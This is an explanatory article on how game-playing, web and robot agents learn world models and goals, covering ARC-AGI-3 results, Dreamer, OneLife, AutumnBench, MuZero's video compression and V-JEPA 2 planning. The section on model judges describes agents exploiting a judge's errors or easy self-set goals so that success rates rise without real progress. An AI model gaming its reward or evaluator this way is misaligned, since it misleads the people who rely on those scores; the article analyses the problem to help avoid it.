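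A program can score highly on the public games without being able to work out their rules. To show this, the Foundation released one that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. A harness that doesn't replay recorded moves can still help in some games and not others. A team at Duke University built one around three public games, and the Foundation then tested it on the rest of the public set with Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of the game tr87, the harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1%, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

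### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 led the semi-private games with 0.50%. An agent would get about that score if it completed only one level in every ten games, the first level of a six-level game, at human speed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower semi-private scores for the next generation of models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That table doesn't specify the game set, but these are presumably semi-private scores too, because the Foundation's policy is to keep public-game scores off its official leaderboard.

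Part of the early failure was due to the harness. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's play, it found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning, and replaced the deletion of old messages with *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

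OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the Foundation later found a similar effect in its own tests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses the Foundation now uses. With the *Standard* harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness also preserves the model's reasoning between actions and compacts long histories. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

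Reasoning effort affected Astra's score much more with the Standard harness than with the adapter. With Standard, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum setting also cost less, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. Apparently, the model needs high effort when it has to reconstruct its understanding on every turn, but not when it retains its earlier reasoning.

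OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement presents the model's 99.9% score as saturating the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scores 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. That headline goes too far, because the adapter behind the 99.9% score contains no advice about the games. It only gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, which a human player also keeps. Still, the testers can't read the preserved reasoning, and the Standard harness has the advantage of treating every company's model the same way.

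The choice of harness also affects which model ranks first. The table combines scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) with ARC Prize's own. The page that gives the higher score for Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't name the harness, but the score is presumably an adapter result, since the model's Standard score is much lower.

| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
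| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of the four when it has to rely on its notes but third when it can keep its reasoning, so noting down what matters seems to be a separate skill from working it out.

The Foundation's competition, whose results came out on 4 December, is harder in some ways because entries run offline on limited hardware and so can't call any of these models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The winning score can't be compared directly with those in the table because the competition has its own games.

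### Does anyone need to design the world model?

In July, the case for designing agents to build a world model looked strong. Twin had not yet appeared, but similar agents already led ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where people report their own scores on the public games. Rodionov's baseline1, which writes a program and checks it, scored 99.0% at a cost of $400. Tycho, which can have a second agent build such a program, scored 100%. Retrodict has a looser requirement, that any proposed rule explain the recorded history before the agent makes more moves, and it scored 99.9%. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on these games with OpenAI's improved settings.

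Two months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly cleared the harder semi-private games, although it was not required to write a program and had no routine for checking one. According to ARC Prize, it still built a world model by writing each game's mechanics as logical rules, and it invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an ARC Prize post with an example from the game s5i5. Astra's notes record the level, the direction a hub is facing and the lengths of several mechanisms in a few characters each, and they list what each control does.

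In notes like these, the hub's direction and the lengths describe the current state, and the list of controls describes how actions change it. A planner needs both, and the model can use them to work out the result of a move before making it. The notes therefore fit the definition of a world model, even though they aren't code that a computer can run.

The accuracy of this world model is harder to measure. Skoutnev and colleagues could measure Twin's errors because its program predicted every cell before each action. Nobody can replay Astra's shorthand in that way, and in the adapter runs much of the reasoning is hidden. The indirect evidence is good, since Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be difficult without predicting what the actions do. But MuZero also plays well with a model that is poor at predicting the results of moves it wouldn't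 make, and Astra's notes could have the same weakness.

Astra wrote rules unprompted in the sense that nobody told it to during the test, but its training may have taught it to do so. The Foundation suspects that training data included earlier versions of its benchmark, which used static puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of these versions, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although this code was not in the prompt. The Foundation also describes how a company could go further by having a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, a loop that could scale to millions of puzzles.

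If something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, Astra's world models would also be the product of design, through the training instead of the harness. There is no public evidence that it did, but the Foundation expected good ideas to move from harnesses into models. It points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting method that outside researchers used with GPT-3, and later became part of the models.

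### Memory may matter more than a simulator

A harness that makes an agent maintain a program also makes it keep a complete record of the game, and some of the benefit may come from the record. In PRO-LONG, the agent keeps its history in an external log and looks up only the parts it needs. According to Strands Agents, a software toolkit that uses the method, PRO-LONG scored about as well on ARC-AGI-3 as two specialised harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. Alexis Fox, who led the work on the Duke harness, won first place in the 2026 competition's paper track with a similar idea, in which the model gets a full history of what it saw and did and writes code to search it.

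Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that falls between the two approaches. Its agents test their ideas about a game with short batches of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remain available when the model's context fills up. They don't have to combine these into a complete simulator. The entry ran a heavily compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the leaderboard visible during the competition, which is separate from the final ranking. Frieder credits many small design and training choices and doesn't single out the files.

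Adding machinery to a harness may not improve its results. According to ARC Prize, one of the three winning entries for the competition's first milestone prize had its best run with all of its extra machinery switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly, so apparent improvements in local tests may not have been real.

The results suggest that an agent needs a reliable memory of the game, and that the strongest models no longer need a harness that forces them to write and check a simulator, at least for games like these. Such a simulator may still help, but a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement, so any benefit would have to show up in the number of actions or the cost. A cleaner test would run a weaker model, whose score could still rise, twice on the semi-private games with the same memory, and require a simulator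 in only one run. A person can also read the simulator's code and find a wrong rule, which is a benefit the score doesn't measure.

### How robust is the ability?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, felt vindicated by Astra's notes. But he says "THE key question" is how robust the ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works. He expects it to do best where answers can be verified and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

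Some later evidence goes against the narrowest version of this doubt. The semi-private games differ from the public ones by design, so a model that had only memorised the public games should have failed on them. Models from Google and Anthropic also scored above 97% within ten weeks of Astra, so a lucky result from one company is an unlikely explanation. But GPT-6.2 Astra still scores about 30 points lower when it can't keep its reasoning between moves, so the ability depends on the test conditions even within the benchmark.

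None of this affects Marcus's larger point, because his view allows for a perfect score in a domain where success can be checked. The Foundation argued in March that reasoning models can automate a task when they know enough about the domain and their answers can be checked exactly. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to remove the first advantage, but it keeps a form of the second because the game always shows when a level is complete.

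### What the games leave out

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have no randomness. Before accepting a game, the designers replay recorded wins and losses to confirm that the same actions lead to the same results. The scores therefore don't measure how well an agent would learn probabilities, such as how often a warehouse robot's gripper slips.

The games contain some hidden variables, such as the countdown in sc25 that Twin failed to handle, and the designers' map of a game stores its hidden state along with the screen image. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so it coped with whatever hidden state the tested games contain. But the benchmark has no separate score for games that depend on hidden state, so the total doesn't show how much hidden state an agent can handle.

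Mistakes also do little harm. Some games have an undo button, and a wrong move usually loses only a few points, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can tell when to be careful.

Above all, every level has a goal, and reaching it produces an unmistakable event. The player knows from the start that a solution exists and that ordinary people have found it in a short session. Players can also confirm what the goal is early on. In the game vc33, people finish the first level in fewer than five actions, so an agent can have an example of the goal almost as soon as it starts.

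## Open worlds with no win signal

In Minecraft, players dig, build and fight in an endless landscape of blocks. They choose their own goals, such as finding diamonds or building a castle, and unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game, Minecraft doesn't signal when they have reached them. An agent can still learn about the rules from every action, but its experience doesn't reveal what it should try to achieve. Researchers have either let agents learn the dynamics first and given them a task afterwards, or built a substitute for the missing signal.

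### Exploring where the model is unsure

Without a reward, an agent needs some other reason to go one way rather than another. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, use the uncertainty of the world model itself. Their agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model from camera images. Alongside it, the agent trains five small networks that each predict an encoded version of the next image from the current state and action. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so they disagree about situations that are new to them. The agent's reward for exploring is the variance of their predictions:

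$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a)\bigr)^2, \qquad K = 5$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. If the five predictions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the disagreement is 0.1. Once the agent has collected enough data in one part of the environment, the predictions converge and the reward there falls towards zero, so the agent gets more reward by going elsewhere.

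This rule handles chance better than simply rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. If a coin in the environment lands on 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, so an agent rewarded for errors could watch the coin forever. But the five networks all learn to predict 0.5, so their disagreement disappears.

Plan2Explore also trains its exploration policy inside the world model, so it can head for places where it predicts the networks will disagree. A version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded experience did worse.

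After the exploration phase, the agent received a reward function. It used the function to label its stored experience, fitted a reward model to the labels, and trained a policy inside the world model without further contact with the environment. On 20 control tasks with simulated bodies, it performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the reward throughout, and on a hopping task it did better.

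The clearest result came from a simulated cheetah. An agent that had collected its data while learning to run forward couldn't run backward or do flips, and scored about as badly on these tasks as one that had explored at random. Plan2Explore did well on all of them. The reward for running backward was

$$r = \max\bigl(0, \min(v_b/10,\ 1)\bigr)$$

where $v_b$ is the backward speed in metres per second, so running backward at 5 m/s earned 0.5 per step. Changing the sign of the speed asks for the opposite behaviour from the same world model. No amount of exploration could have shown which of the two the researchers wanted.

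### Learning rules from a single life

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has only one episode to learn the rules and may die early in it. The paper's system, OneLife, plays a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. The game gives the agent no reward, and its creatures move partly at random.

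The program-writing agents in ARC-AGI-3 could not have modelled these creatures, because their programs return a single next board. OneLife replaces the single program with many small *laws*. Each law has a precondition and an effect, as in automated planning, but the effect gives probabilities for one part of the next state. For example, one law applies when the player faces stone and holds a pickaxe, and its effect adds a stone to the player's inventory.

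The system builds its laws in three stages. A language model first plays the game once, with instructions to discover as many rules as it can. The system then goes through the recording, finds every part of the state that changed, and asks a language model to write a law that would explain the change. Many of these laws are wrong or contradict each other. For skeletons, OneLife wrote one law by which they stand still and another by which they wander. In the last stage, it therefore gives each law $i$ a weight $\theta_i$ and combines the laws that apply:

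$$p(o = v \mid s,a) \;\propto\; \prod_i \phi_i(o = v \mid s,a)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o$ is one feature of the next state, such as a zombie's position, and $\phi_i$ is the probability that law $i$ gives to the value $v$. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of stepping towards the player and a 20% chance of stepping away, while another gives 40% and 60%. If their weights are 1 and 0.5, the combined chance of a step towards the player is 77%. A law with a weight of 0 has no influence. OneLife sets the weights to make the recorded events as probable as possible, and each event affects only the weights of laws that made a prediction about it.

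To test the laws, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with six to ten false ones that break the game's rules. In some, a crafting action produces the wrong tool, and in others the player moves without pressing a movement key. A good model should give the true state the highest probability. The table shows average results over ten trials. The third column averages 1 divided by the rank of the true state, so a model that always ranked it second would score 0.5. The last column counts the corrections needed to turn the model's own prediction into the true next state.

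| Model | True state ranked first | Average of 1/rank | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, weighted by PoE-World's method | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws without weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife beat the version with PoE-World's weighting on 16 of 23 game mechanics, but it still ranked an impossible state above the real one about four times out of five. WorldCoder, which writes a single deterministic program, ranked states less accurately than random guessing.

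Exploration was the weakest part. An agent acting at random survived about 100 steps on average, and the language model about 400. The model often failed to find out what the more advanced tools require, and it forgot things it had learned earlier in the same episode. The later stages can't make up for this because they can only explain changes that appear in the recording.

OneLife also had more help than "unguided exploration" suggests. Its prompt listed the valid actions and mentioned hostile creatures, raw materials, crafting, and resources that require a tool. Khan and colleagues count this as knowledge of the genre rather than of the game, which is fair, but these hints still rule out a lot of aimless exploration. The system also received the complete state as structured text, with no hidden variables and no images to interpret.

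The researchers supplied the goals when they tested whether the laws were good enough for planning. For each of three situations, they wrote a reward function and two plans, and OneLife's model had to predict which plan would earn more reward. It was right all three times, which would happen by chance one time in eight. In one situation, a weak player had to fight two zombies. Making a sword first earned 2.0 and fighting at once earned 1.0. The model predicted 2.03 and 1.67, so it greatly overestimated the reward for fighting at once.

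Crafter's state record contains a counter for each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, defeating a zombie or waking up. The game's designers regard these as accomplishments, but a system that learns only dynamics models them as numbers that go up under certain conditions, like the number of stones in the inventory.

### Giving the task after the exploration

OneLife's tests work only for models that can assign a probability to a complete state. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a benchmark designed so that people could take it too. It has 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. A player explores a world without reward, can reset it at will, and decides when to move on to the test. The player knows the type of test in advance but not its content.

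The 129 tasks are of three types. In one, the player sees a partly hidden sequence of events and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options. In another, one of the world's rules changes, and the player has to report when. In the third, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than the models in every world and on every type of task. Part of this gap comes from how the study defines human performance. Twenty people attempted each task, and the human score is their 80th percentile, whereas each model had one attempt. On a task that can only score 0 or 1, the human score is 1 if five of the twenty people succeed. The models are also old, and the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests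 that newer ones would do much better.

The differences in how people and models explored are more informative than the scores. About an eighth of people's actions were resets and another eighth were pauses, in which they let the world run without intervening. For every model, resets and pauses together made up less than 7% of actions, and Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result or change one detail. Warrier and colleagues suggest that the models didn't recognise resetting and waiting as ways to gain information, although their data can't show that this caused the models' lower scores.

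The models also sometimes answered according to a rule they had inferred while exploring, even after detecting that the test contradicted it.

### How Dreamer learns Minecraft

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn to act almost entirely inside their own world models. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. An encoder compresses each screen image into a short code $z_t$, and a second network keeps a running memory $h_t$ of what has happened so far. Together they form the *latent state*, the counterpart of MuZero's hidden state. The model then makes its predictions from the following parts:

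$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad \hat r_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t), \qquad \hat c_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The prediction $\hat z_t$ uses only the memory, so the model can continue without further images. Because the model samples $\hat z_t$ from a distribution, it can represent chance, which MuZero's deterministic model can't. The *reward head* predicts the reward $\hat r_t$. The *continuation head* predicts $\hat c_t$, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, so Dreamer has an explicit test for the end of an episode, which MuZero lacks. A decoder also reconstructs the image from the latent state, so the state has to keep information unrelated to reward.

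To train its policy, Dreamer starts from a moment in its records and lets the policy act inside the model for up to 16 steps. A value network, called the critic, estimates what would come after that. The return that the policy tries to increase is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\bigl((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\bigr)$$

where $v_t$ is the critic's estimate and $\lambda$ sets how far to trust the simulated future instead. If the model predicts that a step into lava will end the episode, then $c_t = 0$ and everything after that step drops out of the sum. In the real game, Dreamer takes its actions directly from the trained policy, without looking ahead.

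Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signals Dreamer's latent state depends on. Over 14 tasks, performance relied mostly on reconstructing the input and much less on predicting rewards and values, so Dreamer would learn most of the same things about a game if it had no score. MuZero is nearly the opposite, because its model learns only from rewards, values and policies.

In Minecraft, every DreamerV3 agent in the experiment found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Experienced players need around 20 minutes. Earlier agents had needed human recordings or a specially designed sequence of training tasks. DreamerV3 used neither, though it had simplified controls, with single actions for crafting and an easier way of breaking blocks. Each agent found at least one diamond, but could not necessarily do so reliably.

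Minecraft itself doesn't reward players for making a wooden pickaxe, so the researchers added rewards along a sequence of 12 items that leads from a log to a diamond. The agent had to discover how to obtain each item, but the researchers had already chosen which items were worth obtaining.

### Diamonds from recordings alone

An agent can't practise for 1,400 hours where its early mistakes would be dangerous. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore had the next version, Dreamer 4, learn Minecraft from recordings, without playing it. The recordings covered 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and included the video, every mouse and keyboard action, and a log of game events. Dreamer 4 first learned a model that predicts the video, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement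 learning inside the model.

To check Dreamer 4's world model, the team had a person play inside it, with the model generating each frame in response to the mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft model they tested, the player completed only 5, partly because that model soon filled the scene with structures nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in memory, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

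The agent then played 1,000 real games of an hour each and found diamonds in seven of them. An earlier agent, VPT, had learned from about a hundred times as much video and never even made a wooden pickaxe under these conditions.

People defined success more precisely in this experiment than in the previous one. The team chose 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore" and "craft a stone pickaxe", and used the event log to mark when a player had completed one, with these marks as the rewards. For the test, they also wrote a fixed list of 25 instructions, which the agent received one after another. The list begins with ten logs and twenty planks and ends with mining diamonds.

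The paper's comparisons show how much the task labels and instructions contributed. All three agents in the table build on the same world model. The first copies the players without being given a task, the second copies them and follows the list, and the third is the full Dreamer 4.

| Item obtained | Copying, no task | Copying, with the list | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
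| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Telling the agent what to do next raised its success rate for the iron pickaxe by 16.8 percentage points, and training inside the world model raised it by another 12.1. The agent obtained diamonds only after this training. Dreamer 4 therefore needed both a good model and someone who knew the intermediate goals, and Hafner and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of those goals to future work.

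### Novelty as a substitute

If people don't supply a reward, a designer can have the agent generate one. Plan2Explore, for example, gives the agent a disagreement bonus during exploration when its five networks make different predictions. People define success in this phase only through the bonus formula. Sekar and colleagues, however, measured performance on tasks with rewards that people had written. Their results therefore support using novelty to gather data, a more modest role than replacing the goal.

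Novelty alone is a weak goal in an endless world, where there is always another valley the agent hasn't seen. An agent could keep earning the bonus by walking in a straight line and never learn to make a tool. The bonus also doesn't account for danger. The networks' predictions about the bottom of a ravine may differ widely, which makes jumping in attractive unless the agent has some reason to stay alive. Plan2Explore's simulated bodies faced neither problem. Five networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction, and the agent then has no incentive to check it.

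### Goals that the agent sets itself

A language model can choose more specific goals than "go somewhere new". OneLife prompts the model to set itself goals in the form of hypotheses that a particular action in a particular situation will have a particular result. The agent can test each hypothesis by taking the action in that situation and checking whether the result follows. Khan and colleagues evaluated these goals indirectly, by measuring how long the agent survived and how well the resulting laws predicted the game.

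The agent's choice of goals has no such test. OneLife's explorer kept missing the conditions for advanced tools. An agent that counted the goals it had met might not notice such a failure, since it could always choose easier goals. If it sets out to collect wood a hundred times and succeeds every time, its success rate is perfect, but it has learned almost nothing after the first few attempts.

The agent also has to decide when it has explored enough. AutumnBench leaves this decision to the player, and the models often moved on to the test without using a reset to check what they had inferred. Their later mistakes showed up only because Warrier and colleagues tested them.

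### A model as the judge

The most flexible substitute for a win signal is a second model that judges whether the agent succeeded. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for an agent that acts in 3D virtual worlds. A Gemini model proposes tasks and scores the agent's attempts, so the agent can practise in a game that offers no suitable reward. Such a judge can handle requests like "build a shelter near the river" without a hand-written reward function. Its training and instructions then determine what counts as a shelter.

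The judge's error rate matters most when success is rare. Suppose a judge recognises every real diamond but wrongly approves 5% of failed games. In 1,000 games like Dreamer 4's, it would approve the seven real successes and about 50 failures, so about seven out of eight approvals would be wrong. An agent trained on these approvals would mostly learn to reproduce whatever had misled the judge. The event log Dreamer 4 used avoids this problem, but only for events the game already records.

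Training can also make a judge less reliable, because the agent moves towards behaviour that the judge overrates, as the planners in *Goodhart in the Planner* did with learned reward models. If the same model sets the tasks and scores the attempts, the same error can affect both. For example, a model that wrongly treats roofs as optional will ask for shelters and approve roofless ones, and the rising success rate will look like progress. Finding the mistake requires an outside check, such as a person inspecting some of the shelters.

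In AutumnBench, Warrier and colleagues scored only outcomes that a program can check exactly, and deliberately avoided using models as judges. This makes the scores dependable but limits the benchmark to goals that can be defined exactly, such as a target arrangement of cells.

### Learning how a world works and learning what is wanted in it

Dreamer 4 keeps these two kinds of knowledge separate. The part of the network that chooses actions and predicts rewards has access to the world model's state, but the world model isn't given the agent's task. Otherwise, it might learn from the recordings that the instruction to mine diamonds makes diamonds appear, since the two often occur together. The policy learns from the successful recordings, but Hafner and colleagues train the dynamics on an even sample of all recordings, because a model trained mainly on successes would predict success too often.

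The two kinds of knowledge also need different data. Trained with mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model still gained 85% or 100% of the accuracy that the full record provides, depending on the measure of image quality. It had learned most of how Minecraft works from the video, and needed only a small sample of labelled actions to connect the player's controls to it. It could even predict the effects of actions fairly well in two regions of the game for which it had video but no action labels. More video would presumably improve such a model further, but it wouldn't identify the 20 events in the log that should be rewarded.

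In practice, the separation isn't complete. An agent's reward affects which parts of the world it visits, and so what it learns about them, as with the cheetah that could only run forward. Recordings of people also contain some information about what people want. The agent that copied players without being given a task still made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of its games, because players tend to make one. But the recordings don't show whether the contractors wanted the pickaxe itself, wanted the diamonds it would eventually lead to, or made it because they were paid to play.

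## Robots, web tasks and deployed systems

Outside games, the environment rarely signals whether a task is done, and a mistake can cost money or break something. Several systems still plan with learned models because people supplied what the environment did not, usually the goal. Assessing each system therefore requires knowing what it learned, what people supplied, how success was judged, and what the model got wrong.

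### MuZero on YouTube

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained MuZero to choose how much detail an encoder, the program that compresses a video, discards from each frame. The choice is a number from 0 to 255. Lower numbers keep more detail but use more bits, and the whole video has to stay under a target bitrate. If a video starts with somebody talking and ends with a football match, bits used on the talking are no longer available for the match.

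The encoder was a perfect simulator for this task because it returns the exact result of every choice, but running it inside every branch of a search was difficult. In IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's New AI Masters Games Without Even Being Taught the Rules*, Julian Schrittwieser said that AlphaZero would have been "very expensive" for this task. MuZero used the real encoder only for its actual moves and searched in its learned model.

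The objective was harder to supply because it combines picture quality with a limit on size. The usual method subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit, but no single penalty weight suits every video. When Mandhane and colleagues tried this method, their agent needed about 256% more bits than the encoder's standard controller for the same quality.

They replaced the penalty with a competition against the agent's own past. For each pair of video and target bitrate, they stored running averages of the agent's earlier quality, $\bar P$, and of its overshoot, $\bar O$, which is the bitrate minus the target. A new attempt with quality $P$ and overshoot $O$ then earned

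$$\text{return} = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sgn}(P - \bar P) & \text{if } O \le 0 \text{ and } \bar O \le 0 \\ -\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\max(O,0) - \max(\bar O,0)\bigr) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose past attempts averaged 38 decibels of quality and stayed within the size limit. An attempt at 38.5 decibels within the limit wins (+1), while one at 41 decibels that exceeds it loses (−1). The averages improve as the agent does, so it has to keep improving to win. This gives MuZero a clear win or loss, as in chess, but people had already chosen what to measure and put size before quality.

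People also supplied the list of 256 actions, along with statistics about every frame from a first pass over the video, which let the agent anticipate scene changes. The agent learned how each choice affects the rest of the encoding. Wins and losses alone were apparently not enough to learn this, because Mandhane and colleagues found it crucial to train the network to predict quality and bitrate as well. MuZero's model was therefore not purely value-equivalent in this application.

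On 3,062 test clips, the agent used 4.72% fewer bits than the standard controller at the same quality. A variant that also earned credit for saving bits used 6.28% fewer. The first agent exceeded the target bitrate in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard controller. In all these tests, the agent took the action its policy network rated highest, because a search would have taken too long. The learned model's contribution therefore came during training, as in most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues studied.

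Mandhane and colleagues evaluated the agent's choices but not its model's predictions, so the size of the model's errors is unknown. The reward used PSNR, which compares pixels with the original, and the agent mostly improved on that measure. By VMAF, which is meant to reflect perceived quality, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% after the system went live on part of YouTube's traffic. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reported extending the work to how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references, with further savings that it did not quantify. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2022) that the project was "one tiny step into the real world". That description is fair because an encoder is deterministic and can be restarted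 at will, and the agent's bad choices in training do no harm.

### A robot arm that plans towards a picture

A robot arm has no exact simulator of the table in front of it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to turn an image into an array of numbers describing the scene. They then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The second network predicts the array for the next image from the current scene and a movement of the gripper. The robot videos included failed attempts and had no labels for task, reward or success.

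People supply the goal as a photograph. The planner looks for the actions $a$ that make the predicted scene most similar to it:

$$\text{distance}(a) = \lVert P(a;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

Here $P$ is the learned model, $s$ is the position of the gripper, and $z$ and $z_{\text{goal}}$ are the arrays for the current image and the photograph. The planner samples 800 candidate movements, keeps the best ten, samples new ones around those, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, takes a new image and plans again. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds.

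Assran and colleagues tested the model in two laboratories that don't appear in its training data. The table compares it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations. Each percentage is an average over 20 trials.

| Task | Goal images | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a point | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 1 | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 1 | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
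| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 3 | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

In the last row, people split the task into stages by supplying photographs of two intermediate steps. The planner switched between them on a fixed schedule, without checking whether a stage was complete.

The model's most systematic error was in the direction of movement. The robot's base is often out of view, so the model has to infer from the image which way is "forward", and the inferred direction rotated as the camera moved around the table. Assran and colleagues tried camera positions by hand until one worked well. In a separate test with random movements of about 5 cm, the model's estimate of the movement from before and after images was off by about 1.6 cm on average. Replanning after every movement corrects much of this error, and the arm still came within 4 cm of its target in the reaching tests.

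Replanning doesn't help when the planner's measure of distance to the goal is misleading. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), a cup blocks a drawer that the arm has to open. Moving the cup aside doesn't make the scene look much more like the goal, and V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) found a related fault in a later version of V-JEPA 2-AC. Even when computed from real images instead of predictions, that version's distance was a weaker guide to how far the gripper was from its goal than the distance from the paper's own model, so better dynamics alone would not fix the fault.

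One remedy is to learn the measure too. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaced the distance with a learned score, which raised a real arm's successes from 60 to 85 out of 100. With a typed instruction instead of a photograph, the arm succeeded 94 times. The arm can decide when to stop by checking whether the score for doing nothing has levelled off. Increasing model size also raised the success rate of the planner in *RoboJEPA* (2026), which receives only a photograph of the final goal, though the rate generally fell as tasks became more complex.

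### Feasibility, the physical counterpart of legality

A chess server rejects an illegal move, but a robot's controller may accept a command that the robot can't carry out, such as pushing the gripper through a table. It is therefore useful for a robot to predict whether an action is *feasible*, meaning that the arm can carry it out from its current position with roughly the predicted result. A failed action may not come with a clear label, because a movement that stops short could be due to an obstacle, a weak motor or a slipping object.

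Assran and colleagues dealt with part of this by manually limiting each movement to about 13 cm, because larger movements are rare in the training data. The limit works like an action mask, except that it excludes actions whose results the model can't predict well, including some the arm could easily perform.

*WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) learns such a restriction from data. An operator moved a robot arm for about four hours, pushing objects with no particular task. The researchers used this *play data* to train a world model that predicts the next camera image, and an *action sampler* that proposes movements like the operator's. The planner runs Monte Carlo tree search with images as its nodes. Each branch is a short series of movements from the sampler, so the search mostly stays with actions like those in the world model's training data.

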